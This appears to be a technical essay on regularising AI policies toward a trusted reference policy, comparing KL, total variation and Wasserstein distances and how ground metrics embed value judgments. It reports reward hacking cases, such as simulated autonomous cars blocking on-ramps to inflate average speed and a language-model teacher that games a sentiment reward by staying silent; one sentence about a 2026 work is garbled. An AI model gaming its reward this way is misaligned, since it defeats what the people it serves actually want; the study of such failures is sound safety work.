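# Wasserstein distances between policies and the value judgments in their ground metric

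## Staying close to a reference policy instead of describing human values

Designers can try to keep an AI system from doing harm by keeping its behaviour close to behaviour that people already trust, such as that of human workers or an earlier version of the system. This requires a measure of how far apart two ways of behaving are. Wasserstein distances, also called optimal transport distances, are one family of such measures. A Wasserstein distance is the least average distance one has to move probability to turn one distribution into another. It depends on a ground metric, which gives the distance between any two individual actions or situations, and somebody has to choose that metric. The choice may require knowledge of what people value, and staying close to trusted behaviour was attractive because it seemed to need no such knowledge.

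### A robot, a box and a vase

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes a robot that has to carry a box across a room with a vase of water in its path. The robot's policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, or state. When the robot reaches the vase, for example, it might have a 50% probability of going round the left side, 49% of going round the right side and 1% of going straight on. In reinforcement learning, the designer defines a reward, a number that the robot receives for what it does, and an algorithm adjusts the policy by trial and error to increase that reward.

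The people who work in the room care about the box, but also about the vase, the wiring and their own safety. A utility function would combine all of this into one number for each outcome, measuring how good it is for the people concerned. Nobody has such a function for an office. The designer instead has a proxy reward, which is measurable but only approximates what people want, such as one point for each delivered box.

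A robot rewarded only for moving boxes will probably knock over a vase in its path if that saves a second. The designer can subtract points for broken vases, but the robot could also damage electrical sockets and walls, and Amodei and colleagues doubt that anyone could list and penalise every possible disruption. A reward that covers one aspect of a large environment implicitly assigns no value to the rest, so even a tiny gain on the task can outweigh a large loss elsewhere.

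Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, measured how large such a loss can get. One of their test environments is a traffic simulator in which a few autonomous cars drive among many human drivers. The proxy reward is average speed, and the true reward is the negative of all vehicles' total commute time. In ordinary driving, higher average speed goes with shorter commutes. But when an algorithm optimised speed alone, the autonomous cars learned to block the highway on-ramps, which raised the average speed by keeping the highway clear but left the cars on the ramps standing still. The true reward fell from −2,280 under the trusted policy, which was modelled on human driving, to −57,380, about 25 times worse. Researchers call this reward hacking. Under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, a policy hacks a proxy reward if it was optimised for that proxy and earns less true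 reward than the trusted policy does.

Their explanation also suggests a remedy. People choose a proxy reward with familiar behaviour in mind, and there it tracks what they want. Optimisation then moves the policy towards states that people rarely reach, such as cars parked indefinitely on a ramp, where the proxy no longer tracks what they want.

### The regularised objective

The remedy is to charge the policy for leaving familiar ground. The designer picks a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a trusted policy that the new policy $\pi$ must stay near, and replaces "maximise the reward" with

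$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\,r\,] \;-\; \beta\, D(\pi, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

Here $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]$ is the expected proxy reward under the new policy, $D$ measures how far the new policy is from the reference policy, and the weight $\beta$ is the amount of reward subtracted per unit of distance. A designer can also set a distance limit, the largest allowed value of $D$, and maximise the reward within it. The two forms are closely related. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) points out that the weight acts as the Lagrange multiplier on an implied limit, which is the rate at which the maximum reward would rise if that limit were loosened.

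The weight is hard to set. If it is too small, the robot still breaks the vase, and if it is too large, the robot may not do its job. Lindner and colleagues warn that the useful range can be very narrow, so a designer who starts with a high weight and lowers it until the robot does something useful may go in a single step from a robot that does nothing to one that is unsafe. The weight also has to convert units, since distance and reward are generally on different scales.

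### What D can be

Before choosing $D$, the designer has to decide which distributions to compare. One option is to compare what the two policies do in each state. The other is to compare their occupancy measures. The occupancy measure of a policy is the distribution of states and actions that it visits over time, and Laidlaw and colleagues write it as

$$\mu_{\pi}(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,\mathbb{1}\{s_t=s,\ a_t=a\}\Big],$$

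where $\gamma$, a number below one, gives later steps less weight, and the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ equals one whenever the policy is in state $s$ and takes action $a$ at step $t$. The two options can disagree badly. In a simulator of diabetes care, Laidlaw and colleagues show a policy that gives slightly less insulin than the reference policy. Its action probabilities stay close to the reference, yet the small differences add up, and the patients' glucose levels end up far outside the healthy range. Only the occupancy measure registers that.

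Most work then takes $D$ from the family of f-divergences. An f-divergence is a measure of difference that one computes only from the two probabilities of each outcome. Write $P(x)$ for the probability of outcome $x$ under the new policy and $Q(x)$ for its probability under the reference policy. Then

$$D_f(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_x Q(x)\, f\!\left(\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}\right),$$

where $f$ is a convex function with $f(1)=0$, so that identical distributions are at distance zero. Taking $f(t)=t\log t$ gives the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $f(t)=(t-1)^2$ gives the chi-squared divergence and $f(t)=\tfrac12|t-1|$ gives the total variation distance:

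$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

$$\chi^2(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_x \frac{(P(x)-Q(x))^2}{Q(x)}$$

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)=\tfrac12\sum_x |P(x)-Q(x)|$$

Suppose the reference policy is the one above (left 50%, right 49%, through the vase 1%), and training produces a policy that goes left 25%, right 25% and through the vase 50% of the time. The total variation distance is 0.49, which is the amount of probability that moved between actions. The KL divergence is about 1.61 and the chi-squared divergence about 24.3. Nearly all of the chi-squared divergence comes from the vase, because the formula divides by the reference policy's probability, which is only 1% for that action.

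If the reference policy never goes through the vase, any policy that does so even once in a billion runs has infinite KL and chi-squared divergence from it. Any finite limit on KL divergence therefore rules out every outcome that is impossible under the reference policy, which is why Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) prefer KL for safety in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*. Total variation gives no such protection because it never exceeds one.

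A KL limit gives weaker protection than one might expect against outcomes that are merely rare under the reference policy. If an accident has a probability of one in a million under the reference policy, a policy at a KL divergence of only 1 can cause it in more than 9% of runs (putting 0.095 and 0.000001 into the formula gives a divergence just under 1). So staying close in KL keeps a policy safe from such accidents only if the limit is tight or the reference policy's probability of the accident is extremely small.

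### Where designers use it

The best-known use is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of fitting language models to people's preferences. *Semantic-aware Wasserstein Policy Regularization for Large Language Model Alignment* (Na, Na and colleagues, 2026) describes its three stages. Developers first fine-tune a model with supervised learning to get the reference policy. They then train a reward model to score answers, using data about which answers people prefer. Finally, they train the language model to maximize this score minus $\beta$ times the model's divergence from the reference policy.

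The divergence is usually KL, partly for convenience. It splits into a sum over tokens, the words and word fragments the model produces one by one, and for each token the training code only has to subtract $\beta$ times the log ratio of the two models' probabilities.

The reward model is a proxy reward, and it has errors. *From Approximation to Emergence*, a 2026 work on the theory of deep learning, describes the penalty as keeping the policy *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026)

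 calls "optimized" near the region that the reward model saw in training, where its scores deserve some trust. Laidlaw and colleagues' results fit this account. Without a penalty, the score that a larger and more robust reward model gave the answers fell from 16.37 for the reference policy to 9.16. With a KL penalty at its best weight it rose slightly, to 16.81. The larger reward model is itself only a stand-in for human judgment, so these figures show that a penalty can stop one model's errors from taking over, and little about human values directly.

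The second use is offline reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm learns from a fixed dataset and cannot try anything out. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, give healthcare and autonomous driving as fields where trial and error is dangerous. The reference policy is the one that produced the data, called the behaviour policy. If the new policy picks actions that the dataset hardly contains, the algorithm has to guess their value. *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* (2026) explains that errors in these guesses spread because the algorithm builds its value estimates from other value estimates. Keeping the new policy close to the data avoids the guesses.

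Offline learning and RLHF can use the same objective for different reasons. In offline learning, the data may be too sparse even when the reward is exactly right, whereas in reward hacking, as Laidlaw and colleagues stress, the reward itself is wrong. Success in offline learning is therefore weak evidence that staying close to the reference policy protects what people value.

### The hope behind conservatism

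Conservatism tries to limit harm by keeping an agent near familiar states and behaviour. It is appealing because it seems to replace value knowledge, which is information about which outcomes are better or worse for people and by how much. If the reference behaviour is acceptable, behaviour close to it should be nearly acceptable, even if nobody can write down what makes the reference behaviour acceptable.

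Jessica Taylor's work on quantilizers, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute summarises in *New paper* (2015), makes this hope precise. A 0.1-quantilizer ranks the actions of a reference distribution by the designer's imperfect utility estimate and picks at random from the top 10%. If no action has a negative cost, the quantilizer's expected cost is at most ten times that of the reference distribution, because concentrating on a tenth of the distribution multiplies the probability of any action by at most ten. The designer only has to know that the reference distribution has a low average cost, not which actions are costly.

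This guarantee doesn't require a full utility function, but it is limited. MIRI notes that it depends strongly on the choice of reference distribution and that quantilizers do poorly in repeated games. One likely reason is that a robot that quantilizes ten decisions separately can make a particular sequence of actions ten billion times more likely than it is under the reference distribution.

Staying close to a reference policy still requires knowing that the policy is acceptable. Cohen and colleagues assume only that it avoids the particular bad outcomes at issue, which a good track record might establish. But a policy that looks harmless may not be. Doing nothing is safe for a cleaning robot, but Lindner and colleagues observe that a car whose controller does nothing on a highway will probably crash.

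The reference policy that developers use also differs from the trusted policy. For a language model, it is a learned imitation of human writing, and an imitator has to give some probability to things that the people it imitates would never do. Cohen and colleagues trained a language model to play a teacher whose reward was the positive sentiment of a simulated student's replies, with a limit on the total KL divergence from the base model over the conversation. At a limit of 20, the teacher learned to say nothing. Silence drew empty replies, which earned a neutral score of 0.5, and after the first few silences the base model gave further silence a high probability, so staying silent added almost nothing to the KL divergence. When another language model compared transcripts, it rated the base model's teaching better in 88.7% of pairs. This is a failure of the reference policy as much as of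 the distance, so a fair test of staying close to a reference policy should assume that the policy is trustworthy.

### Closeness needs a measure

Even with a perfect reference policy, somebody has to choose $D$. Amodei and colleagues saw this problem in 2016, when they considered penalising a robot for changing its surroundings. A spinning fan is either a constant part of the room or something that changes all the time, depending on how the designer represents the room and measures distance. Lindner and colleagues give an example with higher stakes, in which an AI system runs a chemical plant and is penalised for the mass of waste it releases, compared with a plant that stands idle. Mass is a valid physical measure, but penalising it may lead the system to choose a reaction that yields a small amount of toxic waste over one that yields a larger amount of harmless oxygen.

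The f-divergences, whose formulas contain no distances between outcomes, avoid this by treating all outcomes alike. In the vase example, if the rare third action had been pausing to let a colleague pass, with the same probabilities, the total variation distance would still be 0.49 and the KL divergence still 1.61. Na and colleagues make the same point about words. If a reference model answers "cat" to a question about a picture, a model that answers "kitten" is intuitively closer to it than one that answers "table", but f-divergences do not reflect that.

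A Wasserstein distance can reflect how much two words or outcomes differ, but only once someone has supplied the distances, such as those from "cat" to "kitten" and to "table", or from a pause to a broken vase. If facts about words and rooms are enough to set these distances, staying close to the reference policy can still replace a description of human values. If the distances have to reflect how much each difference matters to people, the designer needs at least part of that description before using the method.

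## How the Wasserstein distance compares two policies

Suppose a robot cleans a kitchen with a cup on a shelf. The reference policy always leaves the cup there. Policy P moves it to a counter 100 cm away in 10% of cases. Policy Q drops it in 10% of cases, leaving it broken 40 cm below the shelf. In the other 90% of cases, both policies leave the cup on the shelf.

Because the reference policy never moves the cup, the KL divergence from it is infinite for both P and Q. The total variation distance is 0.1 for both. Neither measure distinguishes a moved cup from a broken one. A Wasserstein distance gives P and Q different values because it also depends on how far the 10% of probability has moved.

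### Transport plans and their cost

Gaspard Monge posed the underlying problem in 1781. *Computational Optimal Transport* (Peyré and Cuturi, 2018) describes it using a worker who has to shovel a pile of sand into another shape of the same volume, with as little carrying as possible. Here the sand represents probability, and its locations represent outcomes.

Monge required all the sand from one place to go to a single destination. Under that rule the cup problem has no solution, because the reference policy puts all its probability on the shelf, while P puts 90% there and 10% on the counter. In the early 1940s Leonid Kantorovich dropped the rule and let the probability at one place split among several destinations.

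A transport plan lists how much probability goes from each place to each other place. Write $\mu$ and $\nu$ for the two distributions, $d(x,y)$ for the ground distance between outcomes $x$ and $y$, and $T(x,y)$ for the probability that the plan moves from $x$ to $y$. These amounts cannot be negative, and they have to use up the first distribution and produce the second:

$$\sum_y T(x,y)=\mu(x), \qquad \sum_x T(x,y)=\nu(y).$$

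The cost of a plan is each amount times the distance it travels, added up over all pairs. The Wasserstein distance $W_1$ is the cost of the cheapest plan:

$$W_1(\mu,\nu)=\min_{T}\;\sum_{x,y} d(x,y)\,T(x,y).$$

The amounts in a plan add up to one, so $W_1$ is an average distance in the units of the ground metric. If the designer measures the kitchen in centimetres, $W_1$ is in centimetres too.

Only one plan is possible between the reference policy and P, because all the probability starts on the shelf. In that plan, 90% stays there and 10% moves 100 cm, so the distance is $0.9\times 0+0.1\times 100=10$ cm. For Q, the 10% moves 40 cm, so the distance is 4 cm.

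The minimum starts to matter when we compare P with Q directly. Suppose the counter is level with the shelf and the broken pieces lie straight below the shelf, about 107.7 cm from the counter. One plan moves P's 10% directly from the counter to the pieces, for an average distance of 10.8 cm. Another moves 10% from the counter back to the shelf and a different 10% from the shelf down to the pieces, for an average of $10+4=14$ cm. The first plan has the smallest average of any plan, so $W_1$ between P and Q is 10.8 cm.

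Peyré and Cuturi list the conditions for a ground metric. The distance between two outcomes must be zero only if they are the same. It must be equal in both directions, so breaking a cup counts for as much as mending one. A detour through a third outcome must never be shorter than the direct route, which is the triangle inequality. If the ground metric meets these conditions, the Wasserstein distance does too. The proof of the triangle inequality joins a plan from $\mu$ to $\nu$ and a plan from $\nu$ to a third distribution into one plan that covers both trips. A designer who retrains a system several times can therefore add the Wasserstein distances between successive versions to bound the total change, which KL divergence does not allow. For example, if each of three new versions is within 2 cm of the one before, the last is within 6 cm of the first.

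There is a whole family of these distances, one for each number $p\ge 1$:

$$W_p(\mu,\nu)=\Big(\min_{T}\;\sum_{x,y} d(x,y)^p\,T(x,y)\Big)^{1/p}.$$

A higher $p$ gives more weight to long moves. Suppose a third policy always pushes the cup 10 cm along the shelf. Its $W_1$ from the reference policy is 10 cm, the same as P's. Its $W_2$ is also 10 cm, but P's is 31.6 cm because P makes a longer move less often. As $p$ grows without limit, $W_p$ approaches the longest move that every plan must include, which is 100 cm for P and 40 cm for Q. A designer who worries about rare, drastic departures might therefore prefer a high $p$. Raising $p$ does not change the order of P and Q, however, because P is 2.5 times as far from the reference policy as Q is at every $p$.

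The Wasserstein distance is named after someone who used it decades after it was first defined. Rüschendorf (1998), in *Wasserstein-metric*, traces it back to Corrado Gini, who defined it for discrete distributions on a line in 1914, and to Kantorovich's more general version of 1940. Leonid Vasershtein used it in a 1969 paper on large systems of automata, Roland Dobrushin named it after him a year later, and English-speaking authors settled on the spelling "Wasserstein". Statisticians often call $W_2$ the Mallows metric, and in computer vision $W_1$ is called the earth mover's distance. *Why the 1-Wasserstein distance is the area between the two marginal CDFs* (2021) reprints a note in which the mathematician Cédric Villani calls the usual name "very questionable", partly because an explicit definition is hard to find in Wasserstein's own work. Peyré and Cuturi credit the more recent term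 "ground metric" to a 2000 paper on image retrieval by Rubner and colleagues.

### Outcomes the reference policy never produces

P and Q each give positive probability to an outcome that has zero probability under the reference policy. If P moved the cup 1 cm instead of 100 cm, the KL divergence would still be infinite and the total variation distance still 0.1, but $W_1$ would fall from 10 cm to 0.1 cm.

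This matters most for policies with continuous actions. If one controller always turns a steering wheel by 10 degrees and another always turns it by 10.1 degrees, their supports do not overlap. Their total variation distance is one, its maximum, and their KL divergence is infinite. Both values would be the same if the second controller turned the wheel the other way. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions that each put all their probability on one point is the ground distance between those points, here 0.1 degrees.

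The best-known illustration comes from research on image generation. Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou (2017), in *Wasserstein GAN*, considered two distributions in the plane, each spread evenly along a vertical line of length one. The first line is at horizontal position 0 and the second at position $\theta$. If $\theta$ is not zero, the lines share no point, and the distances are

$$W_1=|\theta|,\qquad \mathrm{KL}=\infty,\qquad \mathrm{TV}=1.$$

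The Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric and always finite variant of KL, equals $\log 2$. Only $W_1$ shrinks as the second line approaches the first. The other three stay constant until the lines coincide, then drop to zero.

Training usually changes a system in small steps, each in the direction that reduces some measure of error. On the two lines, total variation and Jensen–Shannon divergence give no such direction, because a small step changes neither of them. Arjovsky and colleagues studied this problem in generative adversarial networks (GANs), then a common way to train image generators. In a GAN, a second network learns to tell generated images from real ones. They argued that real images, like the lines, fill only a thin slice of the space of all possible images, so a generator's images would hardly overlap with them. They replaced the usual measure with an approximation to $W_1$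 and reported more stable training.

A distance that stays finite is purely an advantage for a generator, but for conservatism it also removes the protection for which Cohen and colleagues prefer KL. A Wasserstein limit allows outcomes that the reference policy never produces, as long as their probability times their distance stays small. With a limit of 4 cm, the robot may move the cup 40 cm in 10% of cases or 40 metres in 0.1% of cases. Whether this is acceptable depends on what happens to the cup at those distances, which the designer has to express through the ground metric.

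### A breakage that counts as the smaller change

When distance is measured in centimetres, the policy that breaks the cup (Q) is closer to the reference policy than the one that puts it on the counter (P). If a designer uses $W_1$ as the penalty $D$ in the regularised objective, with a weight of $\beta$ per centimetre, P loses $10\beta$ of reward and Q only $4\beta$. If the designer instead limits the distance to 5 cm, training can produce Q but not P. The robot could then break the cup in up to 12.5% of cases but put it on the counter in at most 5%.

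The calculation is correct, and centimetres are a good measure of where things are, but they don't measure whether the cup is broken. KL and total variation don't account for the breakage either, but they leave P and Q tied, whereas this Wasserstein distance ranks the worse policy as better. The extra information in a ground metric can therefore make a distance less useful for safety than one without it.

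A different ground metric would reverse the order. If the designer set the distance from the whole cup to the broken one at 1,000 instead of 40, Q's distance would be 100 and P's would still be 10. The formula for $W_1$ accepts either number. Cuturi (2013), in *Sinkhorn Distances*, points out that transport distances differ in this respect from other classic distances between distributions, such as KL and total variation, because they have a parameter, the ground metric. (Total variation is itself the special case of $W_1$ in which any two different outcomes are at distance one.)

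### Solving for the cheapest plan

With only three outcomes, the cup problem can be solved by hand. In general, finding the plan with the smallest average distance is a linear program, which means minimising a weighted sum subject to constraints that are also weighted sums. With $n$ outcomes, the unknowns are the $n^2$ entries of the plan, and there are $2n$ constraints, one for each outcome in each distribution. The network simplex, a standard method, starts from a valid plan and reroutes probability until no rerouting lowers the average distance. For P and Q, it could start with the 14 cm plan that passes through the shelf and end with the direct one at 10.8 cm.

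$W_1$ is easier to compute when the outcomes lie on a line, as with speeds or insulin doses. For two samples of equal size, one sorts both and pairs the values in order, starting with the smallest from each. $W_1$ is the average gap between paired values.

Without such a structure, exact computation is slow. According to Cuturi, it takes at least on the order of $n^3\log n$ steps for $n$ outcomes and a general ground metric, and in 2013 a single distance between distributions over a few hundred outcomes could take more than a few seconds. Language models have far larger vocabularies. With 50,000 tokens, one transport plan has 2.5 billion entries, and training would need a new plan for every token the model produces. Practical methods therefore approximate the distance.

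### A trained critic

Arjovsky and colleagues used an equivalent form of $W_1$, the largest gap in average score between the two distributions under any scoring function that changes by at most one unit per unit of ground distance. They trained a neural network, the critic, to find the function that gives the largest gap. In each round they updated the critic five times to score real images higher than generated ones, then updated the generator once to narrow the gap.

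The hard part is keeping the critic's scores from changing too fast. The paper does this by forcing each of the network's weights back into the range from −0.01 to 0.01 after every update, which it calls "a clearly terrible way" to do so. A wide range makes the critic slow to train, and a narrow one can leave the generator with almost no signal.

Clipping the weights also means that the critic estimates $W_1$ only up to an unknown scale factor. The factor doesn't matter for generating images, but it must be known to enforce a limit of 5 cm. Even with the right scale, the estimate is too small if the critic hasn't found the best scoring function. The policy then seems closer to the reference policy than it is, which is worse for a safety measure than seeming too far away.

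### Sinkhorn's alternating scaling

Cuturi made the problem easier by changing it slightly. He subtracted a multiple of the plan's entropy from its cost, where the entropy of a plan is higher the more evenly it spreads probability over the possible routes:

$$\min_{T}\;\sum_{x,y} d(x,y)\,T(x,y)\;-\;\frac{1}{\lambda}\,h(T),\qquad h(T)=-\sum_{x,y}T(x,y)\log T(x,y).$$

The best plan now spreads some probability over expensive routes as well. It is unique, and it always has the form

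$$T(x,y)=u(x)\,e^{-\lambda d(x,y)}\,v(y),$$

with one positive factor $u(x)$ for each starting outcome and one factor $v(y)$ for each destination. Instead of $n^2$ unknowns there are only $2n$, and an algorithm by Sinkhorn and Knopp from 1967 finds them:

1. Fill a table with the numbers $e^{-\lambda d(x,y)}$, which are close to one for short routes and close to zero for long ones.
2. Multiply each row by whatever factor makes it add up to the right probability in the first distribution.
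3. Do the same for each column and the second distribution. This disturbs the row totals a little.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until both sets of totals are right.

For the distance between P and Q, the rows are the places where P leaves the cup (shelf 0.9, counter 0.1) and the columns are the places where Q leaves it (shelf 0.9, broken below 0.1). With $\lambda=0.02$ per centimetre, the starting table and the results of the first row scaling and the first column scaling are

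$$\begin{pmatrix}1.000&0.449\\0.135&0.116\end{pmatrix}\rightarrow\begin{pmatrix}0.621&0.279\\0.054&0.046\end{pmatrix}\rightarrow\begin{pmatrix}0.828&0.086\\0.072&0.014\end{pmatrix}.$$

The columns of the last table add up to 0.9 and 0.1, as they should, but the rows add up to 0.914 and 0.086. After one more round, all totals are correct to within 0.0001, and the plan is

$$\begin{pmatrix}0.816&0.084\\0.084&0.016\end{pmatrix}.$$

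Most of the 10% now takes the detour through the shelf, and the computed distance is 13.5 cm instead of the exact 10.8 cm. Raising $\lambda$ to 0.2 lowers it to 11.1 cm, though a higher $\lambda$ generally takes more rounds. Peyré and Cuturi prove that the plan approaches an exact solution as the weight on the entropy term goes to zero. As that weight grows without limit, the plan approaches one in which the destination is independent of the starting point.

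Each round only multiplies and adds rows and columns, which graphics processors do quickly. Cuturi found the method several orders of magnitude faster than exact solvers. *Near-linear time approximation algorithms for optimal transport via Sinkhorn iteration* (2017) later proved that the method can approximate transport distances in time almost proportional to the size of the table of ground distances.

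Cuturi's method distorts the distance somewhat. When he compared pairs of handwritten digits, with the distance between pixels as the ground metric, his values stayed about 10% above the exact ones even at high $\lambda$. He did not mind, because his distances classified the digits better than the exact distance did. The distortion matters more when the distance between policies has a limit. With $\lambda=0.02$, policy P is 6.5 cm away from itself, since even identical distributions get a plan that moves probability around. That is more than the exact distance between Q and the reference policy. However, Cuturi's value is the average distance over which a valid plan moves probability, so it can never be below the exact distance, which is the smallest such average. A policy that meets the limit by Cuturi's value therefore also meets it by the exact distance, which an imperfect critic does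 not guarantee.

Na and colleagues chose Sinkhorn's method for language models. They compare the two models' probabilities for the next token, given the text so far, and add up the distances over the whole answer. Every prompt and every partial answer needs its own distance, and a few rounds of scaling take less computation than training a critic for this. In preliminary experiments, a critic also failed to keep the model close enough to the reference model. The row factors from the scaling provide a penalty for each token that replaces the log ratio in the usual KL penalty, so the rest of the training code can stay the same. However, their penalty keeps the entropy term, which puts its value below the exact distance, so it lacks the cautious upward bias of Cuturi's version.

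## Ground metrics in use over actions, trajectories and words

Researchers who have built training methods on Wasserstein distances have mostly used an existing ground metric. For robots, this is the straight-line distance between two lists of motor commands. For language models, it is the distance between the vectors that represent two words. Both are easy to compute, and neither requires anyone to decide which differences matter to people. Whole trajectories had no ready-made metric, so designers had to choose which features of behaviour to compare.

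### Actions compared through a critic

In a simulated robot, an action is a list of numbers, typically one for each motor. The Euclidean distance between two actions $a$ and $b$ is

$$\|a-b\|=\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i-b_i)^2}.$$

Wu, Tucker and Nachum (2019), in *Behavior Regularized Offline Reinforcement Learning*, made an early comparison between a Wasserstein penalty and its alternatives. They used four simulated robots (Ant, HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d). For each robot, they partially trained a policy and recorded five datasets of a million steps each, one from the policy as it was and four from versions with different kinds and amounts of random noise. An offline algorithm then tried to learn a better policy from each dataset, with a penalty for straying from the behaviour policy.

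The penalty took four forms. Two were KL divergences, one computed from an estimate of the behaviour policy and the other estimated with a trained critic. The third was $W_1$, also estimated with a critic. The fourth was the maximum mean discrepancy, which compares samples from two policies using a formula for how similar any two actions are. All four produced policies much better than the behaviour policy, and none did consistently better or worse than the others.

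That result depends on careful tuning. For each penalty and robot, Wu and colleagues tried six learning rates and five penalty strengths and kept the combination with the best average over the five datasets. The penalties that used a critic were more sensitive to these settings. A designer who has only a dataset can't test 30 versions of a policy on the real robot, and the algorithm's own value estimates were a poor guide to which version was best. So the penalties tie when designers can tune them equally well, but the Wasserstein penalty may do worse in practice.

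Wu and colleagues define the Wasserstein distance through the critic and do not say how to measure distance between actions. Their code penalises steep gradients to keep the critic's scores from changing too fast, and the usual gradient penalty measures steepness per unit of Euclidean distance. The ground metric was therefore Euclidean as a by-product of the training technique.

### Flow Q-Learning and the "metric-aware" label

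Later methods use an explicit metric instead of the critic. *Flow Q-Learning* (Park, Li and Levine, 2025) starts with a flow policy, a generative model that imitates the actions in a dataset. The model turns random numbers into an action like those in the data through a series of small steps, ten by default. It can imitate data that contain several good solutions to the same task, such as passing a vase on the left or on the right.

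Training a flow policy to earn more reward is difficult, because the training signal has to travel back through all ten steps. Park and colleagues leave the flow policy as a pure imitator and train a second policy that turns the same random numbers $z$ into an action in one step. This second policy minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[-Q(s,a_{\text{one}}(z))+\alpha\,\|a_{\text{one}}(z)-a_{\text{flow}}(z)\|^2\big],$$

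where $Q$ is the estimated value of an action in state $s$, and $\alpha$ is the weight of the penalty.

Like Cuturi's approximation, the penalty can overestimate the squared $W_2$ distance between the two policies but never underestimate it, so a small penalty guarantees a small distance. This is because pairing the actions that come from the same random numbers is one valid transport plan, and the squared $W_2$ distance is the minimum average squared difference over all such plans. Suppose the flow policy steers 10 degrees left for half of the random numbers and 10 degrees right for the other half, and the one-step policy steers the opposite way for each. Both policies steer left half of the time, so $W_2$ is zero, but the penalty is $20^2=400$.

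Park and colleagues include a table that sorts offline methods by their penalty. It lists TD3+BC and AWAC, which use KL, and CQL, which uses chi-squared, as not "metric-aware", and Flow Q-Learning, which uses squared $W_2$, as metric-aware. They say they impose Euclidean distance on the actions because awareness of distance may give the algorithm "a better inductive bias about the similarity between actions", meaning a better built-in assumption about which actions can substitute for each other.

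The division in the table is less sharp than it looks. Park and colleagues note that KL and chi-squared can lose their indifference to distance in practice, for example when the policies are Gaussian. The formulas show how. For two Gaussian policies with means $m_1$ and $m_2$ and the same spread $\sigma$ in every direction,

$$\mathrm{KL}=\frac{\|m_1-m_2\|^2}{2\sigma^2},\qquad W_2^2=\|m_1-m_2\|^2.$$

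Apart from a constant factor, the two penalties are identical, and a designer who picks KL here still charges for squared Euclidean distance.

TD3+BC, for example, penalises the squared difference between the policy's action and the action in the dataset. Park and colleagues list this as a KL penalty, whereas *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Wasserstein Regularization via Optimal Transport Maps* (Omura, Mukuta and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a 2-Wasserstein distance. Both descriptions fit. The penalty is a KL divergence, up to a constant, if the policy's action is treated as having Gaussian noise around it. If the policy always takes one action per state, the penalty is also a squared $W_2$ distance, because all the probability in the data must then move to that action.

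Flow Q-Learning did well on its benchmarks, 73 tasks in robot movement and manipulation. On the 50 OGBench tasks in which it received the robot's state instead of camera images, it succeeded in 43.8% of attempts on average, compared with 31.0% for ReBRAC, a strong method with Gaussian policies, and 28.6% for a variant that trained the flow policy directly through all its steps. Park and colleagues credit the gain mainly to the way they train the one-step policy. The comparisons don't show how much the Euclidean metric contributed, because the rival methods differ in the kind of policy or in how they train it, and ReBRAC also penalises squared differences between actions.

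### Transport maps from convex networks

Omura and colleagues get rid of the critic in another way. They take each action in the dataset and move it to a new place. If the moves follow the gradient of a convex function, a theorem that Yann Brenier proved in 1991 guarantees that no cheaper plan leads from the old distribution to the new one, where cost is squared Euclidean distance. So they train a neural network whose output is always convex in the action, and use its gradient $T$ as the map. For each state and action in the data, the network maximises

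$$Q(s,T(s,a))-\alpha\,\|a-T(s,a)\|^2.$$

The average of the squared term equals the squared $W_2$ distance, even early in training when the map is still poor. With a very high $\alpha$, the actions do not change and the method only imitates the data.

Brenier's theorem is convenient but limits the choice of ground metric, because it applies to squared Euclidean distance. A designer can still stretch or rotate the axes of the action space, but would need a different construction for a ground metric in which, say, all the actions that cause a collision are far from all those that don't.

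The exact distance also applies to a policy that nobody deploys. The map can only move actions that are in the dataset, so it can't supply an action in a new state. Omura and colleagues therefore train another policy to imitate the moved actions, giving more weight to those with high estimated value. The distance between that policy and the data is no longer exact.

For comparison they built a version with a critic, close to the method of Wu and colleagues. It scored well below the transport map on their benchmark, D4RL, where an expert's return scores about 100. On nine tasks in which simulated robots run or hop, the transport map averaged 79.2, the critic version 53.3 and plain imitation 51.9. On three kitchen tasks, the transport map averaged 59.4, plain imitation 51.5 and the critic version 16.8.

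Omura and colleagues noticed that the critic version's actions sometimes strayed far from the data, so they tried penalty weights of up to 400, more than ten times the highest that Wu and colleagues had used. The critic version still performed poorly, most of all on datasets that contained successful behaviour, where staying close to the data would have been enough. This matters for safety because a penalty that is correct in theory can fail to keep the policy near the reference policy if the distance is poorly estimated.

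Omura and colleagues also found that, in the Hopper and Walker2d tasks, the map moved actions from low-reward trajectories further than those from high-reward ones. The pattern was weaker in HalfCheetah. The estimated value of an action determines which way the map moves it and whether the gain outweighs the penalty for moving it, while the metric only sets the penalty per unit of distance, which is the same everywhere.

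### Flow anchoring

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Efficient and Expressive Offline RL via Flow-Anchored Noise-conditioned Q-Learning*, wanted the benefits of a flow policy without running all its steps during training. Their one-step policy turns random numbers $\varepsilon$ into an action $a_\omega$. They pick a random point on the straight line from $\varepsilon$ to $a_\omega$ and compute the flow policy's velocity there. If the flow would carry $\varepsilon$ straight to $a_\omega$, this velocity equals $a_\omega-\varepsilon$. The penalty, $\mathcal{L}_B$, is the average squared difference between the velocity and $a_\omega-\varepsilon$, and computing it takes one evaluation of the flow instead of ten.

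Lee and colleagues prove that this penalty also limits the squared Wasserstein distance between the one-step policy $\pi$ and the flow policy $\pi_{\text{flow}}$:

$$\mathbb{E}_s\big[W_2^2(\pi,\pi_{\text{flow}})\big]\;\le\;e^{2L}\,\mathcal{L}_B.$$

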